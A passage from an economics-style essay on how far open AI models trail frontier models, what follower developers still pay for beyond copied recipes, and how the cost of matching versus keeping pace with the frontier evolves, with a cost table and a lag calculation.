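- *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests made the gap look almost half as large as private ones did. The private results may exaggerate it somewhat, because testers often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower their quality.

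A lag of four to eight months therefore seems more likely than one of exactly four months. The true lag could be longer, because the leading developers don't release all of their best models.

A model that is half a year old can still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly, but that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work. Someone who only wants to use such a model can download its parameters for free instead of repeating the recipe.

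### What followers still pay for

MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend several times as much on experiments and other research computing as on the final runs of their released models. If copying were enough, followers would spend most of their research computing budgets on final runs. Ho takes this as a sign that spillovers have not removed the cost of finding out what works.

Even a complete public recipe like nanochat needs new tests when the size of the model changes. Karpathy had tuned the amount of text per update on a 12-layer model, but twice as much worked better at 26 layers. After similar trouble with another setting, he concluded that tuning at a small scale doesn't transfer. Yet the automated research program made all its discoveries on a 12-layer model, and they worked at 24 layers without difficulty.

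At nanochat's size, checking whether a finding carries over is cheap. A 12-layer run takes about five minutes and costs $2, and a full run costs less than $100. The same check is much more expensive for a developer whose full run costs $14 million.

Followers may also have different chips from the company they copy, as DeepSeek did, and some of their experiments have nothing to do with copying. DeepSeek developed latent attention and a simpler method of reinforcement learning, which other developers could then adopt. MiniMax also pays for video research. The accounts don't show how much of the money goes to reconstructing what others already know, so they give only an upper limit on what a complete recipe would save.

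Ho mentions an old argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that companies have less reason to pay for research if their competitors can use the results at no cost. If copying were nearly free, the leaders would do less research or keep more of it secret, and followers would have less to copy.

### Last year's frontier and this year's

The cost of repeating a recipe depends on whether the follower wants to match today's model or future frontier models, which is why the evidence can seem contradictory. The table uses a hypothetical frontier run that costs $100 million today. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the cost of frontier runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found, and that the cost of matching today's model falls at either MIRI's central rate or the low end of its interval.

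| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at the new frontier | $100 million | $240 million | $576 million |
| Matching today's model, cost halves each year | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Matching today's model, cost falls 20-fold each year | $100 million | $5 million | $250,000 |

Even at the slow rate, a company willing to stay two years behind pays less than a twentieth of what the leader is paying by then. People who say that knowledge makes training cheap can cite the lower rows of the table, and those who say that scale is the barrier can cite the top row.

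A follower who wants to stay close to the frontier gets less relief. Suppose its budget for final runs stays the same. Each new generation of models starts from a higher price, so it takes longer to become affordable. With a 20-fold yearly fall, the follower's lag grows by about 2.7 months every year:

yearly growth of the lag = ln 2.4 ÷ (ln 2.4 + ln 20) ≈ 0.23 years

If the cost only halves each year, a follower whose spending stays flat falls behind by nearly seven more months each year. To keep the lag constant, it has to increase its spending on final runs by a factor of 2.4 a year, as fast as the leader does. If the cost fell faster, the lag would be shorter and keeping it constant would require less money, but the follower's spending would still have to grow at the same rate.

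DeepSeek's compute has grown at about this pace. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took almost three times as many operations to train as V3 did 16 months earlier, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Developers of open models thus stay only a few months behind by rapidly enlarging their training runs as well as by copying, and one that stopped enlarging its runs would probably fall further behind even if every recipe were public.
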